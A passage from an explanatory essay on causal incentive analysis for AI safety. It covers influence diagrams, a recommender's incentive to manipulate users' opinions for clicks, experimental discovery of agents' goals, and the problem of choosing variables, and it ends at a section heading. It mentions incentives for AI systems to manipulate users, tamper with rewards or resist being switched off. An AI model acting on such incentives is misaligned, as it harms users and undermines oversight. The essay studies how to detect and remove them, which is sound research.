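# Causal incentive analysis and the problem of choosing variables for large learned systems

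## What causal incentive analysis needs and what it delivers

Causal incentive analysis is a method for finding what an AI system would gain by affecting the world around it. An analyst draws the system and its surroundings as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks what the system chooses and what its designers want it to maximise. The analyst can then read off the graph which things a system that optimises this goal has reason to influence, observe or respond to. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns such incentives, for example that a system might gain by changing what its users want or by keeping anyone from switching it off. The analysis lets a person check such a claim on paper, without examining the system's internals or running it.

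The graphs are influence diagrams, which people have long used in decision analysis to improve their own decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what machine-learning systems will do. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford lists the paper among the first four from the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey, then at the institute, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded in late 2020. The group studies incentives "in order to design safe and fair AI algorithms".

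### A recommender drawn as a graph

One of the paper's two running examples is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests and so collect clicks. They don't want it to collect clicks by feeding the user polarising material that makes the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues draw this with five variables, where a variable is a quantity with a stated set of values and a stated way both to measure it and to set it:

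- original user opinions, which the user holds before seeing any posts;
- the model of user opinions, which is what the algorithm has to go on when it chooses;
- posts to show;
- influenced user opinions, which the user holds after seeing the posts;
- clicks.

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, can change the second. The original opinions affect both the model and the influenced opinions, and the model affects the choice of posts. The posts affect the clicks both directly, because people click on some things more than others, and through the influenced opinions. No arrow runs from the posts to the original opinions, because those came earlier.

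The drawing becomes a causal influence diagram once each node has one of three roles. "Posts to show" is the decision node, which the system chooses. "Clicks" is the utility node, the quantity the system is to maximise. The other three are chance nodes, whose values depend on the user, chance or other machinery. An arrow into the decision node also means that the system can observe the variable it comes from before choosing.

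Behind the picture sits a fuller model with a function for every node except the decision. In a cut-down version with posts $D$, opinions $O$ and clicks $U$, the functions are

$$O = f_O(D, E_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, E_U),$$

where the $E$ terms are random and stand for everything the diagram leaves out. The decision gets its function last, when the system acquires a policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into what it does. With a policy in place the model gives a probability for every outcome, and therefore an expected utility. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on that score.

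An intervention overrides one of these functions from outside. For example, do($D$ = apolitical) means showing apolitical posts whatever the policy would have picked, and letting the opinions and clicks follow. Interventions also distinguish a causal graph from a record of correlations. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler has a 50 per cent chance of being on, or 90 per cent if the grass is seen to be healthy. Transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves the chance at 50 per cent, because grass has no effect on sprinklers.

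### Reasons to influence

A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the system can influence it and gains utility by doing so. It can be hard to tell whether the influence produces the gain. Suppose the algorithm shows political posts, the user becomes agitated, and clicks go up. The agitation may have raised the clicks, or the user may simply have liked the posts and become agitated without this affecting the clicks.

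The formal definition separates these cases with a hypothetical. Keep the posts as they are, but give the opinions alone the value they would have had under some other choice of posts. If expected clicks change, the algorithm was getting something out of the opinions. For a variable $X$ and an alternative decision $d$, the condition is that every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U_{X_d} - U \mid s\,] \neq 0.$$

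Here $s$ is what the system observes when it decides, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken under $d$, $U$ is the utility with no values replaced, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when only $X$ is replaced by $X_d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive picture in the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, in which the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

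An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition. Suppose political posts always agitate the user and apolitical posts never do. A calm user clicks on 30 per cent of apolitical posts and 40 per cent of political ones, while an agitated user clicks on 50 and 70 per cent respectively. The best policy is to show political posts, for a click rate of 70 per cent. If the user saw the political posts but stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, the rate would drop to 40 per cent, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Political posts raise the click rate by 40 percentage points over apolitical ones, and 30 of those points come through the agitation.

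If calm users clicked on 70 per cent of political posts too, the same swap would change nothing. The algorithm would still agitate people, since political posts would still be its best choice, but it would have no instrumental control incentive on their opinions. A system with no incentive to manipulate anyone can therefore still do harm as a side effect. Carey treats this as a separate problem, called impact incentives.

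All of this required numbers that an analyst rarely has. The method is attractive because it offers a test that needs only the graph. A variable can have an instrumental control incentive exactly when it lies on, or at the end of, a directed path from the decision to the utility, meaning a path that follows the arrows forward all the way. For the recommender, the analyst checks whether the posts can change each variable and whether that variable can change the clicks.

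| Variable | Can the posts change it? | Can it change the clicks? | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | No | Yes, through the influenced opinions | Ruled out |
| Model of user opinions | No | Yes, through the choice of posts | Ruled out |
| Influenced user opinions | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Clicks | Yes | It is the utility itself | Possible |

The table omits the decision node because the system sets it directly. The original opinions meet only one half of the test, since the algorithm would do better if it could pick users with convenient opinions, but its choice of posts can't change the opinions users started with. The designers intended the incentive on clicks. The problem is the incentive on the influenced opinions, in the third row. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong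 emotions could raise the click rate. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which removes the path through the influenced opinions.

### Reasons to observe and to respond

The analyst can use the same diagram to answer two other questions. One is whether a variable has value of information, meaning that the system could reach a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. To test for this, the analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and checks whether the variable still carries information about the utility, given the decision and the system's other observations. The original user opinions pass this test because the algorithm's model of the user may represent them inaccurately.

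A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently when someone intervenes on that variable. The graphical test is to delete the arrows from observations that are useless for the goal and then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Designers may want a response incentive, as with an off switch, or may want to avoid one. In the paper's other running example, a university's grade predictor is given each applicant's high school and so acquires an unwanted incentive to respond to race.

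### What a verdict from the graph is worth

Everitt and colleagues proved their graphical tests sound and complete for settings with a single decision. As Carey explains, a test is sound if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every decision problem with that graph. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone.

For instrumental control incentives, the proofs of soundness and completeness are both short. If no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, then either the decision can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect the utility. Swapping in another value of $X_d$ therefore doesn't change the utility, which proves soundness. For completeness, any graph that does have such a path is compatible with a decision problem in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything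 else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the best policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ alone is given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the later variables on the path copy that 0 and the utility falls to 0. The incentive is therefore present in at least one decision problem with this graph, so no sound criterion based on the graph alone could rule it out.

Note how little the second proof establishes. It shows that some world with these arrows contains the incentive, and that world may look nothing like the one the analyst cares about. "Ruled out" is a firm result, given the graph. "Possible" means only that the graph doesn't settle the matter. Nobody has yet established how often an incentive is really there when the graph permits it, as Carey points out, though he thinks a proof along measure-theoretic lines might be available. (There is a known result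 of this kind for statistical dependence: when a graph permits two variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost every model with that graph.)

The analysis also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. In the invented example, calming the user lowered the algorithm's click rate by 30 points. If the drop had been a hundredth of a point, the graph and the table entry would have been the same. The graph therefore can't show a designer which of two versions of a recommender is worse if both have a path through the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues concede this and call the reliance on structure both a strength and a weakness, since it also lets an analyst reach firm conclusions without knowing any click rates.

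An analyst can rule out an instrumental control incentive only by being confident enough to leave some arrows out of the graph. An extra arrow can create a directed path but never remove one, so drawing every arrow that might exist, though it seems cautious, makes the incentive harder to rule out. If the analyst adds enough doubtful arrows, the test rules out nothing.

### What the analyst has to supply

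*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way of building incentives into personal AI assistants, describes the older analysis as working out an agent's incentives "given a causal graph". Constructing that graph takes a good deal of work, all of it needed before the theorems apply.

The analyst chooses the variables. Everitt and colleagues included "influenced user opinions" in their diagram, and if they had included only posts and clicks, the table would have had no row for it. The analyst also draws the arrows, which requires knowing the causal relationships, and Everitt and colleagues list this requirement as a limit of their method. The analysis also needs one node labelled as the decision and another as the utility. Both are easy to identify for the recommender, because an engineer wrote the code that picks posts and the code that counts clicks.

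The last input is the assumption that the system follows an optimal policy. The graphical test doesn't require computing that policy, but the definitions of the instrumental control incentive and the response incentive refer only to optimal policies. The analysis therefore describes what the task rewards, but doesn't show how far a particular trained system has learned it. A half-trained recommender might never learn that agitated users click more, or it might agitate them for reasons unrelated to clicks.

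The proofs also assume a single decision, which is enough for supervised learning or for choosing a whole policy at once. With several decisions, the incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock. If the system has entered the first digit correctly, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it got the first digit wrong, it has no such incentive, because no second digit will open the lock. He shows that the single-decision test can still rule out incentives in such cases, provided the analyst treats the other decisions as chance nodes. The analyst could instead treat the entire policy as one decision, but then, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their post, can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

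### Much theory and few applications

Causal incentive frameworks have been useful in theoretical work on a range of problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists some of them, including systems that tamper with their own reward function, classifiers that use proxies for protected categories, and how to define deception and manipulation.

In the closing chapter of his thesis, Carey assessed the work against its original goals. He considered the conceptual goal, a more precise language for AI safety, a success, but he called the application to safe design a "partial success at this stage". He pointed to a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive that Ward and colleagues had applied to language models, and to work by Farquhar and colleagues that reduced how much a recommender changed users' preferences, at least in a toy model.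 There were also proposals to use the concepts for measuring manipulation and for safety audits. But he judged the practical follow-ups few and their prospects uncertain, partly because an analyst has to know so much before the graphical tests apply.

That judgement still seems to hold in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is theoretical and uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Practical uses seem to be exceptions. One example is *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), which diagrams a coding agent's choice to execute or reject a script.

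Causal incentive analysis has clean theorems and an explicit safety purpose, but after several years it has found little practical use. There are four explanations for this. The first is that nobody knows the causal graph for the systems that people now most want to analyse. The second is that analysts must choose variables before they can draw a graph, and two competent analysts could divide up the same system differently and reach different verdicts. The third is that software tools and the habits of AI evaluation favour other methods, above all running a trained model on tasks and scoring the results. The fourth is that the lack of use is hardly a failure, because the method was meant for reviewing a design before anyone builds it, so one would expect few applications to finished language models.

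## The view that the causal graph is not known

Everitt and colleagues admit that an analyst has to know the causal relationships before drawing the graph, and point out that causal models in general have this problem. Their partial reply is that in incentive design, many of the relationships follow from the designers' choices about the system and its objective.

For the recommender, this reply covers only the arrows inside the software. The engineers know that the model of user opinions affects the choice of posts, because they wrote the code that connects them. They can't tell from the code whether posts change people's opinions, or whether changed opinions lead to more clicks. The incentive that worried the designers depends on those two arrows. Much the same is true of other incentives that matter for safety, since they tend to involve users, overseers and other factors outside the software.

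Drawing every doubtful arrow doesn't help, because the test may then rule out nothing. The relationships may also change over time, and Everitt and colleagues admit that causal diagrams struggle to express this. On this view, the method has few applications because it needs causal knowledge to reach conclusions about incentives, and nobody has that knowledge for the systems that people most want to analyse.

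### Two graphs that fit the same data

A company that runs a recommender may be unable to work out the arrows from its logs, however many posts and clicks they record. Carey gives an example of this problem in an appendix to his thesis. A system chooses $D$, which is 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ copies it, so $W = D$. In one graph, $W$ has an arrow to the utility $U$, and $U = W + D$. In the other, it has no such arrow, and $U = 2D$. Both graphs produce the same data because $W$ always equals $D$.

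| Situation | $W$ | $U$ if $U = W + D$ | $U$ if $U = 2D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $D = 1$, with do($W = 0$) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without interventions, only the situations in the top two rows can occur, and those rows are the same for both graphs. A policy can change how often each row occurs but not what it contains, so the two graphs predict the same data under every policy. The best choice is also $D = 1$ under both graphs.

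The two graphs imply different answers about whether the system has an instrumental control incentive on $W$. The test for this incentive keeps $D$ at 1 and gives $W$ the value it would have had under $D = 0$, which is 0. If $U = W + D$, the utility drops from 2 to 1, so the system was gaining utility through $W$ and has the incentive. If $U = 2D$, the utility stays at 2 and there is no incentive. The bottom row of the table shows that a single experiment, do($W = 0$) while $D = 1$, would distinguish the two graphs.

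The invented recommender from the previous section has the same problem. Its two versions differed only in how often calm users would click on political posts, and only one version contained an incentive to agitate people. Political posts always agitated the user, so no calm user ever saw one, and the company's logs would look the same in both versions.

Carey gives a companion example in which the direction of an arrow is uncertain. Two variables $Y$ and $W$ are always equal, and $U = W + D$, so the records again look the same whether $Y$ produces $W$ or $W$ produces $Y$. If $Y$ produces $W$, setting $Y$ to 1 raises the utility. If $W$ produces $Y$, setting $Y$ does not affect the utility, and the system can have no incentive to respond to $Y$.

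Both graphs in each pair are valid descriptions under some weaker notions of causality in the older literature on influence diagrams. The best decision is the same in both, so either graph is enough to find it, but the choice between them matters a good deal for explaining why that decision is best.

These examples are extreme because one variable copies another exactly. In real logs, some users would stay calm after seeing political posts, and the analyst could compare their clicks with those of agitated users. But the comparison is fair only if whatever kept those users calm does not affect clicks in some other way. For example, people who find politics boring may both stay calm and click less.

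Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, found the same limit with trained agents. Their agents had to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand. Agent A had trained only on mazes where the type of floor indicated the pill's side, and agent B had trained on every combination. When the researchers only observed the agents in mazes of agent A's kind, both went left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor. Agent B's figure stayed at 0.996, while agent A's fell to 0.536, close to chance, because agent A had learned to follow the floor. The uncertain arrows here run into the system's decision rather than out of it, but observation failed in the same way. Déletang and colleagues add that after discovering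 that an agent doesn't rely on the expected cue, it can be much harder to find out what it relies on instead.

Causal discovery, the study of how to infer causal graphs from data, has many methods that don't require experiments. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) review them in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* and stress that they all rely on assumptions. The output is often a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. This is a problem for incentive analysis because graphs in the same class can differ in the direction of an arrow, and Carey's companion example shows that this can change the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues also reject asking a language model to fill in the arrows, because nobody could then tell whether an arrow came from evidence about the world or from associations in the model's training text.

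### Finding the graph by experiment

The natural reply is to run the experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for doing so, which finds the arrows and also identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The procedure relies on defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent under this definition because it would change its prices if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

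To test for this kind of adaptation, an experimenter has to change the rules that determine what effects actions have. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable $X$ with a mechanism variable $\tilde X$, which represents the rule that produces $X$. Setting $X$ changes its value on one occasion, with no chance for the system to prepare, whereas setting $\tilde X$ changes the rule for every occasion, so the system can learn about the change and adapt. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable and how the mechanisms respond to one another.

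Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$ and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility ($U$) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary graph is $D \to X \to U$. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, $\tilde U$ is the cheese rule $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule.

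If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese either by arriving there and finding it, or by slipping left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

If it heads left, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30.$$

Suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn will go left. The same thing happens if the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

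| Slip rule | Cheese rule | Success going right | Success going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.75$ | $q = 0.9$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| $p = 0.75$ | $q = 0.1$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| $p = 0.25$ | $q = 0.9$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Algorithm 1 turns such results into a mechanised causal graph. It starts with a leave-one-out search, in which the experimenter fixes every variable except one, changes one of the fixed variables, and checks whether the free variable behaves differently. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the changed variable to the free one. In the mouse's case, this search finds arrows from both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

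The mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Algorithm 1 then picks out what the mouse wants for its own sake. An arrow between mechanisms counts as terminal if it passes two tests:

- The response must survive when the experimenter cuts off the downstream effects of the variable that the agent seems to care about. The cheese has no downstream effects in this graph, so $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ passes. The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ fails, because once the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is.
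- The response must disappear when the experimenter cuts off the effects of the decision. If the mouse ends up in a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ passes again.

Algorithm 2 then assigns each variable a role. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. So $D$ is the decision, $U$ is the utility and $X$ is a chance variable. The result is an ordinary causal influence diagram, so the graphical test applies. Since $X$ lies on the path from $D$ to $U$, the mouse can have an instrumental control incentive on its position.

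### A redesign that depends on the mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues also tried their approach on the recommender and found a problem with the proposal to reward it for predicted clicks. The graphical test rules out an incentive to influence users' opinions in that design.

The mechanised graph depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose engineers trained the click predictor on data from past users, as is common. If those users had reacted differently to the posts they saw, the predictor would have learned to predict different clicks, and the recommender would have learned a different policy. The graph therefore contains a chain from the rule for how opinions change, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way, since it adapts to how they can be influenced.

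Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different kind of predictor, since they ask for one that leaves out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, for instance by predicting how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone. But the diagram is the same for both predictors, so the graphical test gives the same result. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, write that the case "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They propose trusting the graphical test only when no arrows run into any mechanism other than a decision rule.

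This example strengthens the view that missing causal knowledge is what holds the method back. An analyst who knows every arrow between the ordinary variables may still need to know how the rules that determine those variables depend on one another.

### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph if five assumptions hold:

- each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each;
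- every agent plays optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter has changed;
- an agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks the same one;
- only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows running into them;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes through any deterministic rule.

Some of these conditions are technical. The indifference condition, for example, rules out the mouse changing its habits arbitrarily when its choice makes no difference, because an experimenter could mistake that change for a response. Kenton and colleagues consider the condition on connected groups the most restrictive. It fails when a robot and a human share a goal, and Algorithm 2 then merges them into one agent.

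Optimal play seems harder to meet as a condition. A recommender that hasn't trained for long enough might not respond to a small change in how opinions affect clicks. The experimenter would then miss an arrow and might not recognise the utility as a utility. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) makes the related point that the arrows into a decision rule in a mechanised graph reflect assumptions about how the agent reasons. These arrows therefore describe the agent as well as its surroundings.

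The system must also be able to respond. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning have a fixed policy after training, so they don't adapt when the world changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent. This makes sense, since the goal-directedness comes from training, but the experimenter then has to retrain the system to see how its policy responds to a new mechanism.

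It is even harder to set mechanisms at will outside a simulator. For the recommender, an experimenter would have to make users' opinions respond to posts in any way they chose, for example so that political posts calm people down, and nobody can do this to real users. Zheng and colleagues say more generally that experiments are often expensive, slow, unethical or impossible, which is one reason causal discovery so often relies on observational data.

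Kenton and colleagues do offer a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. Algorithm 2 will still find a decision, possibly along with some false positives, if the variables include the decision's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, if that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and if the experimenter can make at least one intervention that the agent can respond to by changing its policy.

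### What the experiments cost

Even with every intervention available, the leave-one-out search is expensive. For each variable, the experimenter tries every combination of values of the others. With $n$ binary variables there are $2^{n-1}$ combinations for each, so the total number of experimental conditions is

$$n \cdot 2^{\,n-1}.$$

By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, 10 variables need 5,120 conditions and 20 variables need about 10.5 million. Mechanisms count as variables too, so the recommender's five variables become 10 once each has a mechanism, and a diagram with 10 ordinary variables has 20 in total.

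These numbers are also underestimates, because a mechanism usually has more than two settings. A binary variable with three binary causes can depend on them through any of 256 deterministic rules. Each condition needs many repetitions, since the experimenter is comparing probabilities, and some conditions need a new training run. These experiments are feasible for a mouse in a three-square world but not for a large model.

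Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the search with faster algorithms, but warn that these usually require stronger assumptions. For the ordinary variables, they cite a result from Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. Experimenters who can randomise only one variable at a time may need $N - 1$ experiments for $N$ variables, but $\log_2(N) + 1$, rounded down, are enough if they can randomise any number at once. For 20 variables, that is five experiments instead of nineteen.

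Testing many pairs together reduces the number of experiments needed. In each experiment, the experimenter randomises about half of the variables and observes the rest. The experimenter then regroups the variables and repeats this until every pair has been tested with one variable randomised and the other left free, which reveals any effect of the first on the second. Observing all the variables without randomising any can then reveal pairs that are linked even though no effect appeared in the direction tested. The arrow between those pairs must run the other way.

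Each of these experiments is a full randomised trial with many settings, so five of them cannot be compared directly with five of the 10.5 million conditions, but the reduction is still enormous. However, Eberhardt and colleagues have to assume that there are no hidden common causes, no bias in which cases enter the data, and no feedback loops. A recommender's data could easily violate the first two assumptions. A big news story can change both what people think and what they click on, and people who dislike the posts may stop using the service and drop out of the data.

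Feedback is a problem for the mechanisms because, when two agents adapt to each other, each one's decision rule depends on the other's and the arrows form a loop. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) handles loops with close to the smallest possible number of experiments, but it leaves open what happens with interventions that alter a variable's rule without cutting it off from its causes, as changing a mechanism often does. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) still describes work on loops as scarce, and its method covers only linear relationships. The mouse's decision rule isn't linear in $q$, because with $p = 0.75$ it stays the same until $q$ crosses one half and then flips.

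In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues avoid using an explicit graph in some settings. They object that the earlier procedure requires someone to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that it returns only a yes or no on whether something is an agent. They instead score how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. In one example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

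For Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, MacDermott and colleagues can compute this score without a causal model. They still need to be able to run different policies in the environment, so logs alone are not enough. They tested the method only in a grid of 40 squares and warn that it may become intractable in larger problems. The score measures how strongly the behaviour points to a given goal, but it doesn't show which variables the system would use as means to that goal.

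When a simulator has only a handful of variables, experiments can reveal the causal graph. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software. Not knowing the graph is a much more serious obstacle when the causal effects pass through real people, or when each experiment requires retraining a large model. All of these methods also require someone to choose the variables first.

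### Using the graph to change a system

Suppose an analyst has the correct graph and finds that a recommender may have an incentive to manipulate its users. The analyst still needs data to judge how strong that incentive is, but the definition depends on how the same person would have clicked on the same posts with different opinions, which nobody can observe. In Carey's two-graph example, the experiment do($W = 0$) could replace this hypothetical because nothing was random. In general, he writes, measuring the strength of an incentive from realistic data will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

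Removing the incentive also requires causal knowledge. One approach is a path-specific objective, which rewards a system for its effects along some paths in the graph but not others. A recommender with this objective would get credit for showing people posts they like, but not for clicks it gets by changing what they like. Under the heading "Practicability", Carey uses this approach to explain why so few researchers have tried incentive concepts in experiments.

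Carey argues that to implement a path-specific objective, designers must either use the system's own causal model of how it manipulates people and give it an incentive to ignore that effect, or find out how users' preferences develop naturally and train the system to serve those preferences. Most leading systems don't use explicit causal models. There are theoretical arguments that very capable agents must learn causal structure, but that knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Data on natural preferences can also be expensive, since a company would have to learn how people's tastes develop without its recommender's influence. Carey adds that the safer system might not perform as well as the one it replaced.

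## The view that the answer depends on which variables are chosen

Even if an analyst could run unlimited experiments and obtain the true causal graph for any list of variables, they would still have to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms can't do this. On this view, the lack of applications is due more to this gap than to missing causal knowledge.

This objection often conflates the claim that an analyst can choose among many sets of variables with the claim that no set is better than any other. The first claim is plainly true, but it is a problem only if different sets lead to conflicting verdicts. If the second were true, the analysis would be nearly worthless, because an analyst who disliked a verdict could switch variables until it changed, and nobody would have grounds to object.

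### A thermometer in three roles

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. Three modellers study this process with flawless experiments but include different variables.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
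| Thermometer and reading | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

A model of how a thermometer is designed might include the blueprint, the thermometer and its readings as variables. A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is the utility. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer counts as the decision. A modeller who leaves out the readings finds a designer whose goal is to get a certain kind of thermometer built.

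Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, and this seems right. The experimental results don't conflict either, because the meaning of the thermometer's mechanism variable depends on whether the model includes the blueprint. When the blueprint is included, the variable stands for the rule that turns blueprints into thermometers, which a new scale doesn't change. Without the blueprint, it stands for how often each kind of thermometer is made, and a new scale does change that.

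If a modeller leaves out a utility, the variables with arrows into it generally look like utilities, and if they leave out a decision, the variables it directly affects look like decisions. The first error happens because the test for a utility involves cutting off a variable's downstream effects, and an experimenter can't cut off effects that aren't in the model.

The mouse on the icy floor shows how leaving out a variable can misidentify an agent's goal. Suppose the experimenter records only the mouse's choice and its final position, not the cheese. When the floor becomes slippery enough, the mouse changes direction, and the model has no link from its position to a later variable that could be cut. The position therefore counts as the utility, and the graph represents the mouse as wanting to be in the right-hand square. The graph will predict the mouse's behavior well only while the cheese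 stays in place.

Leaving out clicks would also mislead the recommender's designers. The users' influenced opinions would become the utility, so the system would appear to have the goal of making users agitated. The designers would then have no reason to examine how the system is rewarded for clicks, which is where Everitt and colleagues looked for a remedy.

Other choices are less harmful. Suppose an analyst keeps the decision and the utility but drops a chance variable from the middle of a path. An arrow then connects the variables on either side of it, so the test gives the same result for every remaining variable, unless effects cancel out exactly. The analyst can't test the dropped variable.

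Merging variables can make a ruled-out incentive possible, but it can't rule out a possible one. For example, posts might change people's political opinions, while clicks depend only on their opinions about cooking. If the analyst merges both into a single variable called "opinions", that variable lies on a path from posts to clicks, and an incentive is possible under the test. If the analyst keeps them separate, neither lies on such a path, and the test rules out both incentives. These results are compatible because "possible" means only that the graph doesn't settle whether there is an incentive. A choice of variables that changes the decision or the utility is more serious, because the analyst is then asking about a different goal.

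### The actor and the critic

In a private communication in 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a harder case to question the reliability of incentive analysis. His example, which Kenton and colleagues discuss at length, concerns an actor-critic system. This is a common design in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards.

The actor chooses an action $A$. The action influences the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic produces $Q$, a list of the reward it expects from each possible action, and $Y$ is the entry for the action that the actor takes. The actor's utility is $Y$, which means that it follows the critic's advice. The critic's utility rewards accurate predictions:

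$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 5. A trained critic predicts these rewards exactly, so $W$ is 0, and the actor goes right. If someone swaps the rewards and retrains the system, the critic predicts 5 for left and 1 for right, and the actor goes left. The system as a whole steers towards states with high rewards, so a sensible analysis should find that the system has reason to influence both $S$ and $R$.

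An analyst might reasonably treat the actor as machinery, since it only follows advice. In the resulting graph, $Q$ is the only decision and $W$ the only utility. The critic's choice affects $W$ through the prediction, and neither $S$ nor $R$ lies on that path. The critic also shapes the rule that the actor learns, but this influence would appear only in a mechanised graph. The test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward. This result is wrong for the system as a whole, though it is correct for the critic alone, which gets a $W$ of 0 for an exact prediction whether the reward is 1 or 5.

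Kenton and colleagues' algorithms would catch this mistake. They identify $A$ as a decision with utility $Y$, and $Q$ as a decision with utility $W$, so the correct graph has two agents. But an instrumental control incentive is defined for a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that capturing the combined influence of actor and critic would require a new concept. Applying the old test to one agent at a time wouldn't help, because the actor's utility $Y$ depends on its action and the critic's list, so $S$ and $R$ don't lie on the path from $A$ to $Y$ either.

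The third graph leaves out the critic. Its one decision, $A$, affects $S$, which affects the utility $R$. The test now correctly permits an incentive on both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this graph an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

| Graph | Decisions and their utilities | Result for the state and the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | $Q$ for $W$ | Incentive ruled out, wrongly |
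| Actor and critic as two agents | $A$ for $Y$, and $Q$ for $W$ | Single-agent test doesn't apply |
| Coarse graph without the critic | $A$ for $R$ | Incentive possible |

The graph with the critic as the only agent is wrong, and experiments would expose the error. The other two graphs are both correct, and the less detailed one gives the useful answer, but the algorithms give an analyst no reason to drop the critic. Kenton and colleagues favour the less detailed graph's result because it matches intuition. An analyst facing an unfamiliar system would instead want to use the graph to check whether their intuition is right.

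### An older problem in the theory of causation

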